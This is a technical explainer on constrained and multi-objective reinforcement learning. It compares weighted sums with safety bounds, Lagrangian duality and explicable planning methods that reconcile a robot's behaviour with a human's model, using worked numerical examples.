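As with the clifftop robot, the human still expects the same behaviour, but the threshold has moved, here from 1/2 to 3/4. The threshold is h/(10 + h), where h is the best value in the human's model.

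The discount factor can have a similar effect. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with 0.99. A designer who revises their estimate of the human's patience may therefore change the scale of the human's model tenfold.

Dividing each model's values by their range removes this problem, and Perny and Weng do something similar. But this scaling wouldn't help a weighted sum find the compromise, since the values in the table already have the same range.

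If a safety bound is set at 80% of the best value in the agent's model, multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't change which policies meet it, but adding a constant can. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 4 to every reward in the agent's model raises every policy's value by 40. The three policies are then worth 50, 48 and 40, and the bound is 40, so even the expected policy meets it. The weighted sum would still rank the policies in the same order. A designer who sets the bound as a percentage of the best value therefore has to decide what a value of zero means.

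### Ties and coin tosses

At w = 1/2, the efficient and expected policies both score 5 and the compromise scores 4.5. A solver may return either of the tied policies, and the score doesn't show which one is safe. A small error in the human's model can also break the tie. If the designer estimates the best value in that model at 10.1 instead of 10, the unsafe policy wins.

Every random mixture of the two winners also scores 5. A robot could choose at random at the start, following the efficient policy with probability 0.8 and the expected policy with probability 0.2. This mixture has a value of 8 in the agent's model and 2 in the human's, so it meets the bound and does better than the compromise. But it lies partway along a side of the achievable set, so no weight makes it the only best policy.

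The mixture also meets the bound only on average. In four runs out of five, the robot follows a policy worth 10 in the agent's model, and in the fifth it follows the expected policy, which is worth 0. If the expected policy is dangerous, anyone near the robot during that fifth run is in danger. The mixture would also fail a bound that has to hold from every state, because once the coin has selected the expected policy, the rest of the run is worth 0.

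Random choice can also be hard to justify outside medicine. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, discusses the problems of accountability and explanation that random choice creates for websites and self-driving cars.

If the choice comes up repeatedly, the robot can alternate between objectives instead. Roijers and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) for two objectives. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), and alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating requires no randomness, but the robot has to keep track of which objective's turn it is, and any single turn may still be unsafe.

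### A weight that is large enough

A designer can guarantee a bound in the agent's model by making w large enough. Let π_A be the best policy in the agent's model and π_w the policy with the highest weighted sum. Since π_w scores at least as much as π_A,

w × V_A(π_w) + (1 − w) × V_H(π_w) ≥ w × V_A(π_A) + (1 − w) × V_H(π_A).

Rearranging this gives a limit on the loss in the agent's model:

V_A(π_A) − V_A(π_w) ≤ ((1 − w)/w) × (V_H(π_w) − V_H(π_A)).

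The last bracket can't exceed the range of values in the human's model, which is 10 in the example. The best value in the agent's model is 10 and the bound is 8, so the designer can accept a loss of up to 2. The bound is therefore met if 10 × (1 − w)/w ≤ 2, or w ≥ 5/6.

This argument uses only the fact that π_w has the highest sum, so it holds even if the models have different transitions or discount factors. If a local search instead stops at a policy whose sum is ε below the maximum, the possible loss in the agent's model grows by ε/w.

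For the three policies in the table, any weight above 1/2 would be safe. The higher figure of 5/6 also covers other possible policies. For example, a policy worth 7.9 in the agent's model and 10 in the human's would break the bound and still have the best weighted sum at any weight from 1/2 up to about 0.826.

The guarantee can lead to a policy that does poorly in the human's model. At w = 5/6 the robot takes the efficient policy, which is worth 0 there. Suppose a fourth policy is worth 8.5 in the agent's model and 6 in the human's. It meets the bound, and the robot would choose it at any weight between 0.32 and 0.8. At 5/6 the robot still takes the efficient policy, giving up 6 in the human's model to gain 1.5 in the agent's.

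A bound that must hold from every state is harder to guarantee. If there is no discounting and the robot has a 10% chance of reaching some state, a loss of 10 there lowers the value at the start by only 1. That is within the allowed loss of 2, even though the policy's value from that state may be zero.

If the models differ only in their rewards, the policy with the highest weighted sum is best from every state, so the designer can repeat the calculation for each state and use the largest weight. That weight may be close to 1. For example, in a state where the best remaining value in the agent's model is 0.1, the 80% bound allows a loss of only 0.02. If the human's values there span a range of 10, the weight has to be at least 0.998. When the transitions differ, the best policy from the start needn't be best from the other states, so this calculation gives no guarantee.

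### A bound in the human's model

The same problem arises if the designer sets the bound in the human's model. Suppose a policy must be worth at least 1 in that model, and the designer wants as much value as possible in the agent's model. The compromise is again the best of the three policies, but no weight makes the robot choose it. With a weight above 1/2, the robot breaks the bound. With a weight below 1/2, it meets the bound but earns nothing in the agent's model.

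Swapping the models in the derivation shows that the loss in the human's model is at most w/(1 − w) times the range of the agent's values. The allowed loss is now 9, so any weight up to 9/19, or about 0.47, is sure to meet this bound. To guarantee both bounds this way, a designer would need a weight of at least 5/6 and at most 9/19, which is impossible. The compromise policy meets both bounds. Choosing the efficient policy with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and the expected policy otherwise, also meets both, but only on average.

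### Stating the bound as a constraint

In a constrained MDP, the designer chooses one return to maximise and sets a minimum for each of the others. Of the three policies, the designer rejects the expected policy because it is worth less than 8 in the agent's model. Of the remaining two, the designer picks the compromise because it has the higher value in the human's model.

Larger problems have too many policies to list. If all the returns belong to one MDP with one discount factor, a linear program over the state-action frequencies can find the best policy. It uses the flow equations of an ordinary MDP, plus one inequality for each bound. Each inequality cuts off part of the polytope of possible frequencies, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between two of the original corners. The policy at such a point chooses at random, but Szepesvári notes that with n bounds, some optimal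 stationary policy randomizes in at most n states.

Hanni and colleagues point out that the linear program doesn't directly apply to two models with different transitions, because the objective and the constraint would then use different frequencies.

If the policy must be deterministic, the problem is hard even with one set of transitions. Szepesvári explains a proof based on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. In a network of N points, a robot earns 1 each time it leaves the start and nothing elsewhere. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every N steps is worth 1/(1 − γᴺ), and a lower and an upper bound can force the value to be exactly this number. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets both bounds is then as hard as deciding whether the network has such a route, which is NP-complete.

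Another of Szepesvári's examples shows that the best constrained policy can also depend on where the robot is likely to start. The robot starts on the left or the right, and only the first step counts. On the right it earns 1 for both the objective and the constraint. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 for the objective and −1 for the constraint. The constraint's expected return must be at least 0.

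If the robot starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/4. Its constraint return is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1/4 = 0, because good results on the right make up for breaches on the left. If the robot always starts on the left, it must never move right. A designer who considers the move dangerous would have to require the bound to hold from each state separately, as Hanni and colleagues do.

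### The price of a bound

Lagrange multipliers turn a constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. A multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price for each unit by which a policy misses or exceeds the bound. For the bound of 8 in the agent's model, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_H(π) + λ × (V_A(π) − 8).

For a fixed λ, the term 8λ does not depend on the policy, so maximising L is the same as maximising a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ). A multiplier of λ = 1 gives w = 1/2.

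| λ | Weight w | Efficient | Compromise | Expected | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 | −6 | 4 |

Each value in the last column is an upper limit on what any policy that meets the bound can achieve in the human's model, because the second term of the Lagrangian is never negative for such a policy. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this limit lowest. Here that multiplier is 1 and the limit is 2.

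The duality gap is the difference between this limit and the best value a policy can reach within the bound. If the robot has to choose one of the three policies, its best choice is the compromise, worth 1, so the gap is 1. If it may choose at random, the 80/20 mixture reaches 2 and the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for constrained MDPs with one set of transitions and one discount factor. The proof assumes that policies may choose actions at random, rewards are bounded, and some policy does strictly better than every safety bound.

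The proof is based on how the best achievable value changes as the bound becomes stricter. If we average the state-action frequencies of the best policies for two bounds, some policy has the averaged frequencies, so its values are also the averages. The best value at a bound halfway between the two is therefore at least the average of the two best values. In the example with coin tosses, the best value in the human's model is 10 − c for a bound c between 0 and 10. Without coin tosses, it is 10 at a bound of 0, and 1 at any bound above 0 and up to 8. At a bound of 4, halfway between 0 and 8, the robot then gets 1, which is less than the average of 5.5.

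Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural network policies. If the network can approximate every policy to within ε, the error in the normalised state-action frequencies is at most ε/(1 − γ), so a good enough network leaves almost no gap.

### Weights that change

A defender of weighted sums can therefore reply that constrained methods use weighted sums too. They only choose the weights differently, raising the multiplier when the policy misses a bound and lowering it when the policy exceeds one. In the example, the rule could be

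new λ = λ − 0.1 × (V_A(π) − 8),

with any negative result replaced by zero. If λ starts at 0.9, the method runs through the following rounds:

| Round | λ | Best policy at that λ | Value in the agent's model | Value in the human's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Expected | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.7 | Efficient | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Efficient | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | Efficient | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | Efficient | 10 | 0 |

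In round 6, λ is back at 0.9 and the cycle repeats. The averages over a cycle are 8 in the agent's model and 2 in the human's, the same as for the best coin toss, and the method reaches these proportions without anyone tuning a weight. But each round still produces either the unsafe policy or the one that is worthless in the human's model, never the compromise, so a designer who stops the method and keeps its latest policy gets one of those two.

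The four researchers who proved that the gap is zero later examined this problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The robot meets the requirements by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

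Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the weighted sum can't distinguish the right policy from the others.

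When the duality gap is zero, the designer can thus find out how much the best policy can achieve, but may not be able to identify the policy. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers reduce a constrained problem to an ordinary one. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a solver with the right multipliers can return a deterministic policy even when every such policy is wrong for the constrained problem.

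He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice gets the same expected result whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Alice needs a strategy that Bob can't exploit by changing his own. Similarly, a constrained solver needs a policy whose Lagrangian doesn't get worse when the multiplier changes.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multipliers while the robot works. They first train one policy that takes the multipliers as part of its input, so that it acts optimally for any multiplier values. Each multiplier then tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on one requirement. They prove that the robot meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the updates and B limits how far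 any single reward can be from its target.

In a test on the monitoring problem with 1,000 rounds of ten steps, the policy kept switching between always leaving region 1 and always staying there, and spent a third of its time there on average. A standard method that improves the policy gradually also met the requirement on average over 400,000 rounds, but it reacted slowly. One multiplier passed 1 at around round 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until around round 390,000, and the robot fell further behind in the meantime.

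In a larger test, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. The requirements apply to long-run averages, which suits a monitoring task but gives much weaker protection when a single breach can injure someone.

Szepesvári suggests changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, so that the policy can settle at a random mixture of actions. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the first action costs 1 but the robot has to take it at least half the time. With a slow policy and a fast multiplier, the probability of the first action settled at one half. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between the two actions. He says that nearly all the learning papers that use two speeds change the policy faster, but that he has not seen a complete proof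 that changing it more slowly works. Paternain and colleagues likewise describe existing algorithms as changing the policy faster than the multipliers.

### Duality with two models

The result on the duality gap assumes one set of transitions, so it doesn't cover an agent and a human who disagree about what actions do. The achievable set is still convex if policies can use memory and choose at random, and the gap is then zero as long as some policy does strictly better than the bound. This guarantee doesn't extend to stationary policies.

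The robot with two locked doors shows the difference. Suppose key 1 works in the agent's model and key 2 in the human's, and the designer requires a value of at least 1/4 in the agent's model. The best stationary policy chooses a key by a fair coin toss at each door and is worth 1/4 in the human's model. The dual problem gives a limit of 3/4 on the value in the human's model, so the gap is 1/2. With memory, the robot can reach this limit by choosing key 1 for both doors with probability 1/4 and key 2 for both with probability 3/4.

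*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) finds a similar gap when a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. In its example, the objective uses one end of the range and the constraint uses the other, as if they belonged to two models. The gap disappears when the two ends are equal. So with two models, a designer may adjust the multiplier correctly and still aim for a value that no stationary policy can reach.

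### Can one reward express a bound?

The reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton underlies this dispute. According to the hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with bounds on values, because combining the rewards usually isn't enough to solve them. But he also sees his results as a reason to keep improving single-reward methods, since a constrained solver can use such methods as components while it adjusts the weights.

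A supporter of the hypothesis could question whether people want strict bounds. If the bound is 8 in the agent's model, a policy worth 7.99 in that model and 10 in the human's ranks below the compromise, which is worth 8 in the agent's model and 1 in the human's. Few people would give up 9 in the human's model to gain 0.01 in the agent's. A strict bound makes more sense when crossing it leads to a substantially different outcome, such as a fall instead of a long detour.

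Szepesvári's conclusion applies to a reward defined on the original states and actions. If the state also records how much of a safety budget the robot has used, the reward can depend on that amount. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and reduces the reward when that cost exceeds its limit. The penalty can then apply only to runs that have used up their budget, whereas a penalty on the overall expected cost applies equally to runs that have used little of it. On several benchmarks, this approach did better than leading constrained methods in expected value, in keeping to the limits, or in both.

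The size of the penalty determines which guarantee the designer gets. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two sizes of penalty. In an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, the reward becomes minus infinity once the robot overspends its budget. Any policy that might overspend then has a value of minus infinity, so the method aims for one that stays within budget with probability 1. If the budget required a total of at least 8 in every run, the method would reject the 80/20 mixture.

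The 2026 method uses a finite penalty instead. Each step changes the reward by the difference between a function of the old record and the same function of the new one. When these changes are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last records. Because each change is bounded, one can prove limits on how much reward the robot loses and how far it violates the constraints while it learns. However, a large enough gain elsewhere can again outweigh a violation.

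A designer may not know which behaviour an ordinary penalty of a given size will produce. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, cite earlier work in which negative rewards for unsafe states led to policies that were too cautious or too risky, depending on the numbers. They instead express the requirement as limits on probabilities. In their example, a robot that can't observe its surroundings perfectly has to pick up a cup without hitting a storage unit. It must end up holding the cup with a probability above 0.8 and keep the probability of a collision below 0.2.

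The robot updates these probabilities as it makes observations. It has to meet the limits after every possible sequence of observations, so a good result in one run can't make up for a bad one in another. However, Wang and colleagues have to cap the number of steps, because without a cap no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind.

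## How do robots use weighted sums to meet human expectations?

Explicable planning uses a weighted sum to keep a robot's behaviour close to what people expect. Someone who watches a robot and knows its goal will expect the behaviour that is best in her own model of the robot and its surroundings. If her model is wrong, the robot's best plan can look strange to her. To darken a bright room, for example, a robot might save battery power by standing in front of the window, when she expected it to lower the blinds or switch off the lights. This example comes from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. In their formulation, the robot chooses the plan π with the lowest

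cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan the human expects, dist measures how much two plans differ, and α is a weight. At α = 0 the robot takes its cheapest plan, and a larger α moves it towards the expected one. Zhang and colleagues call α simply the relative weight. The name "reconciliation factor", which Hanni and colleagues attribute to them, appears in later work for a similar weight.

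The second term compares plans rather than their values. In the clifftop example, the human values the edge route at 54 and the inland route at 81. A distance between plans shows that the edge route isn't the one she expected, but not how bad she thinks it is. A harmless surprise can therefore count as much as an alarming one.

### Learning expectations from labels

The robot has no direct access to the human's model, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from how people interpret plans. They assume that an observer understands an action by linking it to a task. In their example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations, and the observer labels each action "collect", "store" or "observe". If the rover drives somewhere and then straight back for no apparent reason, she leaves the return trip unlabelled. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have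 a label. A related measure, predictability, also depends on whether she correctly guessed the next task.

Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field to predict these labels for new plans. This statistical model assigns a sequence of labels to a sequence of observations, which here are the robot's actions and the states they lead to. The planner uses the predictions during its search to favour plans that people would find easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues think a robot is unlikely to raise its score by adding pointless actions, because people label an action according to its context.

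In a simulated rover world, the predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Even with these rough predictions, the planner produced significantly more explicable plans than one that considered only cost. In six trials of a version that favoured predictability, plans were 0.4% to 12% longer, averaging 6.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others, but only the robot could tell which. Its least-effort plan sometimes used extra moves with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos of the least-effort plan and the explicable plan for each of eight towers. They labelled 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% in the explicable ones. On average, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable ones 9.65.

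The researchers chose towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use. The participants understood the robot's plans better, but they only watched it, so the results don't show that people would work better or more safely beside it.

### Comparing distributions of behaviour

A robot whose actions have uncertain results can't be judged on a single plan. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, compare trajectories instead, where a trajectory τ is a complete sequence of states and actions. Let p_A(τ) be the probability of τ when the agent follows its policy in its own model, and p_H(τ) the probability that the human gives it. The agent maximises

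E[Σ γᵗ r_A(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ × D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H),

where λ is the reconciliation factor and the last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = Σ_τ p_A(τ) × log(p_A(τ)/p_H(τ)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Gong and Zhang wanted each trajectory to occur about as often as the human expects, so they decided against simply rewarding trajectories that she thinks likely.

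Suppose the human at the clifftop expects the robot to go inland with probability 0.8 and along the edge with probability 0.2, and still believes it has a one-in-five chance of slipping on the edge. She therefore gives a safe walk along the edge a probability of 0.16. Always taking the edge has a divergence of log(1/0.16), or about 1.83, and always going inland has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The difference is about 1.61. The edge is worth 9 more in the agent's model, so a robot that has to commit to one route goes inland when λ exceeds 9/1.61, or about 5.6.

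If the robot may choose at random, its best policy is to go inland with a probability that rises smoothly with λ. That probability is 5% at λ = 2, 50% at about 5.6 and 76% at 20, and it approaches 83% as λ grows. No policy brings the divergence to zero, because the human expects occasional falls but the robot never falls.

The divergence becomes infinite if the human gives zero probability to something that can happen. No finite reward can then compensate, however small λ is, so the agent has to avoid the event completely if it can, even if the event is harmless and the alternative is dangerous.

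### Learning one reward from pairs of trajectories

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Only two terms in that sum depend on the human, and Gong and Zhang combine them into a surrogate reward:

u_H = log T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + log π_H(aₜ | sₜ).

T_H is the human's belief about what actions do, and π_H is the policy she expects. The surrogate reward is high when she would expect both the action and its result.

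To estimate it, the agent shows people two segments of its behaviour and asks which one they expected more. The model assumes that they choose segment 1 with probability

exp(Σ u_H over segment 1) / [exp(Σ u_H over segment 1) + exp(Σ u_H over segment 2)].

A neural network is then fitted to their answers. The agent adds λ × u_H to its own reward, plus bonuses for randomness in its policy and in the results of its actions. These bonuses come from the p_A part of the divergence.

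This avoids the problem of two sets of state-action frequencies. The divergence is an average over trajectories the agent produces in its own model, so the search needs only that model and the surrogate reward. But the agent optimises how closely its actual behaviour matches what the human expects, rather than the value of that behaviour in the human's model.

The exact terms also balance each other. If the human is right about what an action does, the bonus for random results cancels the average of log T_H, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out unpredictable places. Gong and Zhang normalise the learned reward because they can't collect enough comparisons to determine it uniquely. Normalising may upset this balance, and also changes what a given value of λ means.

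### Tests in simulation and on a slippery road

Gong and Zhang tested the method in four simulated worlds. In the first two, the human overestimates the robot's risk of falling into a pit when it passes nearby. In the other two, she thinks the robot slips on ice and copes well with sand. It actually handles ice well, but it gets stuck on sand in the third world and only slows down on it in the fourth. The table gives the average return in the agent's model for Explicable Policy Search, for agents trained only on the agent's reward or only on human expectations, and for policy shaping, which multiplies the action probabilities of two separately trained policies.

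| World | Explicable Policy Search | Agent's reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Pit, second layout | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Ice or impassable sand | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Ice or slow sand | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

With Explicable Policy Search, the robot took a detour around the pit. It chose the ice when the sand would have trapped it, and crossed the sand when it was only slow. But Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand for each world, to values between 2.0 and 2.8. Their appendix shows that raising λ moves the robot's behaviour towards the human's expectation in every world. In the third world that expectation leads to the sand, so avoiding the sand there depended on the choice of λ.

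Gong and Zhang report that their method had the highest explicability score in every world, but these scores are hard to interpret. The score is meant to be a negative KL divergence, which can't be above zero, yet most of the scores are between 20 and 95. They closely follow the returns, so they may include the returns. Subtracting the returns would put the method behind the agent trained only on expectations in both worlds with ice and sand.

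They also ran an online study about a self-driving car on a sleety day, when the car in front suddenly slows down. Of 14 valid participants, 12 expected braking to work well despite the slippery road. The agent's reward came from participants' ratings of what matters in driving, such as keeping a distance from the car in front. An agent trained only on that reward changed lanes at once, while one trained only on participants' expectations braked and stayed in its lane, which made a collision more likely. The agent trained with Explicable Policy Search braked first and then changed lanes.

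Eleven new participants gave Explicable Policy Search, the compromise, an average rating of 7.6 out of 10. They gave braking alone, the most dangerous behaviour, 5.9 and steering at once, the safest, 5.0. The returns were 11.0, 9.6 and 11.9 respectively. The ratings differed significantly among the three agents (p = 0.037), but the test treated all 33 ratings as independent even though each person had rated all three agents.

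### When the expected behaviour is dangerous

Hanni and colleagues describe a robot arm that hands a box to a person. It can put the box at location A, close to her, or at location B, farther away. A cup stands near A, and the robot may knock it over. Knocking over an empty cup hardly matters, so in that case the robot should use A, as she expects. If the cup is full, spilled water could cause an electric shock. The person may be unable to see whether the cup is full, but the robot has this information.

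Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 6 in the human's model. The agent's model gives the same values if the cup is empty. If the cup is full, the agent's model includes a 5% chance of a spill worth −200, so A is worth 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0. With a weight w on the agent's model, A then scores 10 × (1 − w) and B scores 6, so the robot chooses A whenever w is below 0.4. A designer who tested a weight of 0.3 with empty cups would always see the right behaviour, but the robot would also choose A with a full cup.

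The person expects A only because she lacks one fact. She doesn't want to risk a shock, so a robot that meets her expectation acts against her interests. A higher weight on the agent's model would solve this case, but in other problems no weight selects the policy the designer wants. Hanni and colleagues instead require a minimum value in the agent's model. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) also address safety for agents that are still learning, where they say little had been done.

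### Changing the human's model

The robot could also tell the person that the cup is full. B would then be the best choice in her model too, and the robot could use it without surprising her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the human's model that make the robot's plan optimal in it. The paper looks for the shortest such explanation after the robot has chosen its plan.

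Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, choose the plan and the explanation together. Their algorithm, MEGA, minimises

(number of corrections) + α × (extra cost of the plan in the robot's model),

and the plan has to be optimal in the human's model after the corrections. Here a larger α moves the robot towards its own cheapest plan, the opposite of its effect in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

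In one example, a robot has to take a photograph in a collapsed building, but its commander still has the old map. Rubble blocks the route she expects. The robot can use a passage that the collapse opened, which requires three corrections to her map. It can also clear some rubble and take a more familiar route, which requires one correction. Even the plan closest to her expectations needs an explanation, so a method that only adjusts the robot's behaviour can't fully solve the problem.

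The average figures from their mock rescue problems show how the trade-off works:

| Plan | Corrections to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully explicable | 0 | 16 |

If these averages described a single problem, MEGA would choose the fully explicable plan for α below about 0.13, the balanced plan for α from there up to 0.5, and the robot's best plan above that. Meeting expectations without explanation nearly triples the plan cost, a far larger increase than in Zhang and colleagues' rover tests.

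MEGA must solve a new planning problem for every version of the human's model it considers. In one test problem, raising the number of differences between the models from two to ten made even an approximate form of MEGA take about 300 times as long. The number of corrections is also a crude measure of effort, since one surprising fact may be harder to accept than three ordinary ones. The method also assumes that the human accepts every correction.

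The robot's behaviour can also change the observer's model. Suppose the clifftop observer believes the chance of slipping is one in five, as firmly as if she had seen one slip in five crossings. After watching 16 crossings without a slip, she lowers her estimate to 1/21. The edge route is then worth about 81.4 in her model, and she expects the robot to take it. A robot that always goes inland to match her expectations never gives her that evidence. Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change the human's beliefs. They consider this reasonable for stubborn biases, but not for someone who lacks information.

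### Do people expect the best plan in their own model?

Gong and Zhang allow the human to make random errors, but Hanni and colleagues assume she is a rational observer. Chakraborti and colleagues collected some evidence on this assumption by showing 27 participants rescue routes on a map that might be out of date. Participants had to judge whether each route was optimal and could ask for an explanation. As expected, they asked less often when the route was optimal on their own map, but they still asked almost a third of the time. When the route was not optimal on their map, they failed to ask 20 to 25% of the time.

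The first figure comes from only 13 responses, so it represents about four requests. The scoring also encouraged participants to ask for explanations. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. If the explanation settled the question, asking for it gave a higher expected score unless the participant was more than about 93% sure of the answer. A request therefore doesn't necessarily mean the route was unexpected. The failures to ask are harder to explain if the participants were rational, and Chakraborti and colleagues attribute them mostly to people's limited ability to work out the best route.

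### Estimating the human's model

A robot can fail to meet even a perfectly rational observer's expectations if it misjudges what she believes. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* distinguishes the human's model of the robot from the robot's approximation of it, but then uses one symbol for both because the approximation is all the robot has. Suppose the clifftop observer believes the chance of slipping is 2%, but the robot thinks she believes it is 20%. The edge route is then worth 86.4 in her model, and she expects the robot to take it. If the robot goes inland because of its wrong estimate, it loses 9 in its own model and also surprises her.

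Hanni and colleagues assume that the agent has the human's model, and suggest that experts could supply it or the agent could learn it from feedback. But feedback is ambiguous because it reflects both what a person wants and what she believes. If someone expects a car to brake on an icy road because she doesn't know how slippery it is, an agent that assumes she does know might conclude that she doesn't mind a collision. Gong and Zhang cite earlier work in which a person's mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions led an agent to learn the opposite of her real preferences.

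Their surrogate reward avoids this problem because it needs only the combined effect of her beliefs and preferences on what she expects. The robot at the table could use this combined effect to predict that putting the box at B will surprise her, but not to work out which of her beliefs is wrong. It would need a more detailed model of her beliefs to know that it should mention the cup.

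## How can a safety bound be enforced when two models are in play?

The robot that has to keep a box away from a full cup needs a rule that no gain in the human's model can override. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues get such a rule by giving the two models different jobs. The agent's model determines which policies are allowed, and the human's model ranks the allowed ones. The agent looks for a stationary deterministic policy π that maximises

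V_H(π, s) subject to V_A(π, s) ≥ δ × V_A*(s) for every state s.

Without the bound, one policy would be best from every state in the human's model, but with it there may be no such policy. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms in turn, and each room offers a detour that reduces the remaining value in the agent's model by 15%. At δ = 0.8, the bound allows either detour but not both, since taking both would leave 0.85², or about 72%, of the value. The human's model values the first detour at 10 and the second at 5, without discounting. Taking only the first detour is worth 10 from the first room and 0 from the second, while taking only the second is worth 5 from either room, so neither policy is best from both.

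Hanni and colleagues therefore look for a Pareto set of safe policies. A safe policy belongs to this set if no other safe policy is at least as good from every state in the human's model and better from at least one. They compare policies across the starting states of one model, whereas the rest of the literature on several models uses Pareto optimality to compare policies across models.

### Why the linear program fails

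With two sets of transitions, a linear program needs frequencies μ_A for the bound and μ_H for the objective, but the flow equations don't require both to describe the same policy. On the clifftop with δ = 0.95, the program could use the edge route to meet the bound and the inland route to maximise the objective. It would then return a value of 81 in the human's model, although the only safe route is worth 54 there.

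To tie the two together, the policy's action probabilities must agree in every state:

μ_A(s, a) × Σ_b μ_H(s, b) = μ_H(s, a) × Σ_b μ_A(s, b).

Both sides contain products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. The yes-or-no variables that Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch use for deterministic policies would remove the products, and a designer could add the safety bound to their integer program. Hanni and colleagues instead search the policies directly.

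### Pruning and searching

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the search begins by discarding actions. Let Q_A*(s, a) be the value in the agent's model of taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The planner keeps the action only if

Q_A*(s, a) ≥ δ × V_A*(s).

No policy that takes a in s can be worth more than Q_A*(s, a) from there, so a discarded action cannot be part of a safe policy. On the clifftop with δ = 0.95, the test removes the inland route at the start, since 81 is below 85.5. It doesn't remove every unsafe policy. Each of the two detours passes it, because the test assumes the robot makes no further sacrifice.

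The exact search starts from the best policy in the agent's model and changes one action at a time, making only changes that don't raise the value in that model. Once a policy breaks the bound in any state, the search abandons that branch, because further changes of this kind can't raise the values. It evaluates the surviving policies in the human's model and keeps those that no other survivor dominates.

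This procedure reaches every safe policy. If a safe policy differs from the agent's best one in several states, then in at least one of those states, switching to the agent's best action does not lower the policy's value in the agent's model. If every such switch lowered the value, making all of them would lower it too, but that produces the optimal policy. The new policy is therefore also safe, and it has one fewer difference. Repeating the argument gives a chain of safe policies that leads back to the agent's best policy, and the search follows such a chain in reverse. Hanni and colleagues note that starting from the human's preferred policy and improving it until it becomes safe would be simpler but can miss members of the Pareto set.

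The greedy search needs much less work because it returns a single policy. It also starts with the agent's best policy. It accepts a change to one action if the change doesn't make the policy worse in the human's model and the resulting policy is safe, and it stops when no such change remains.

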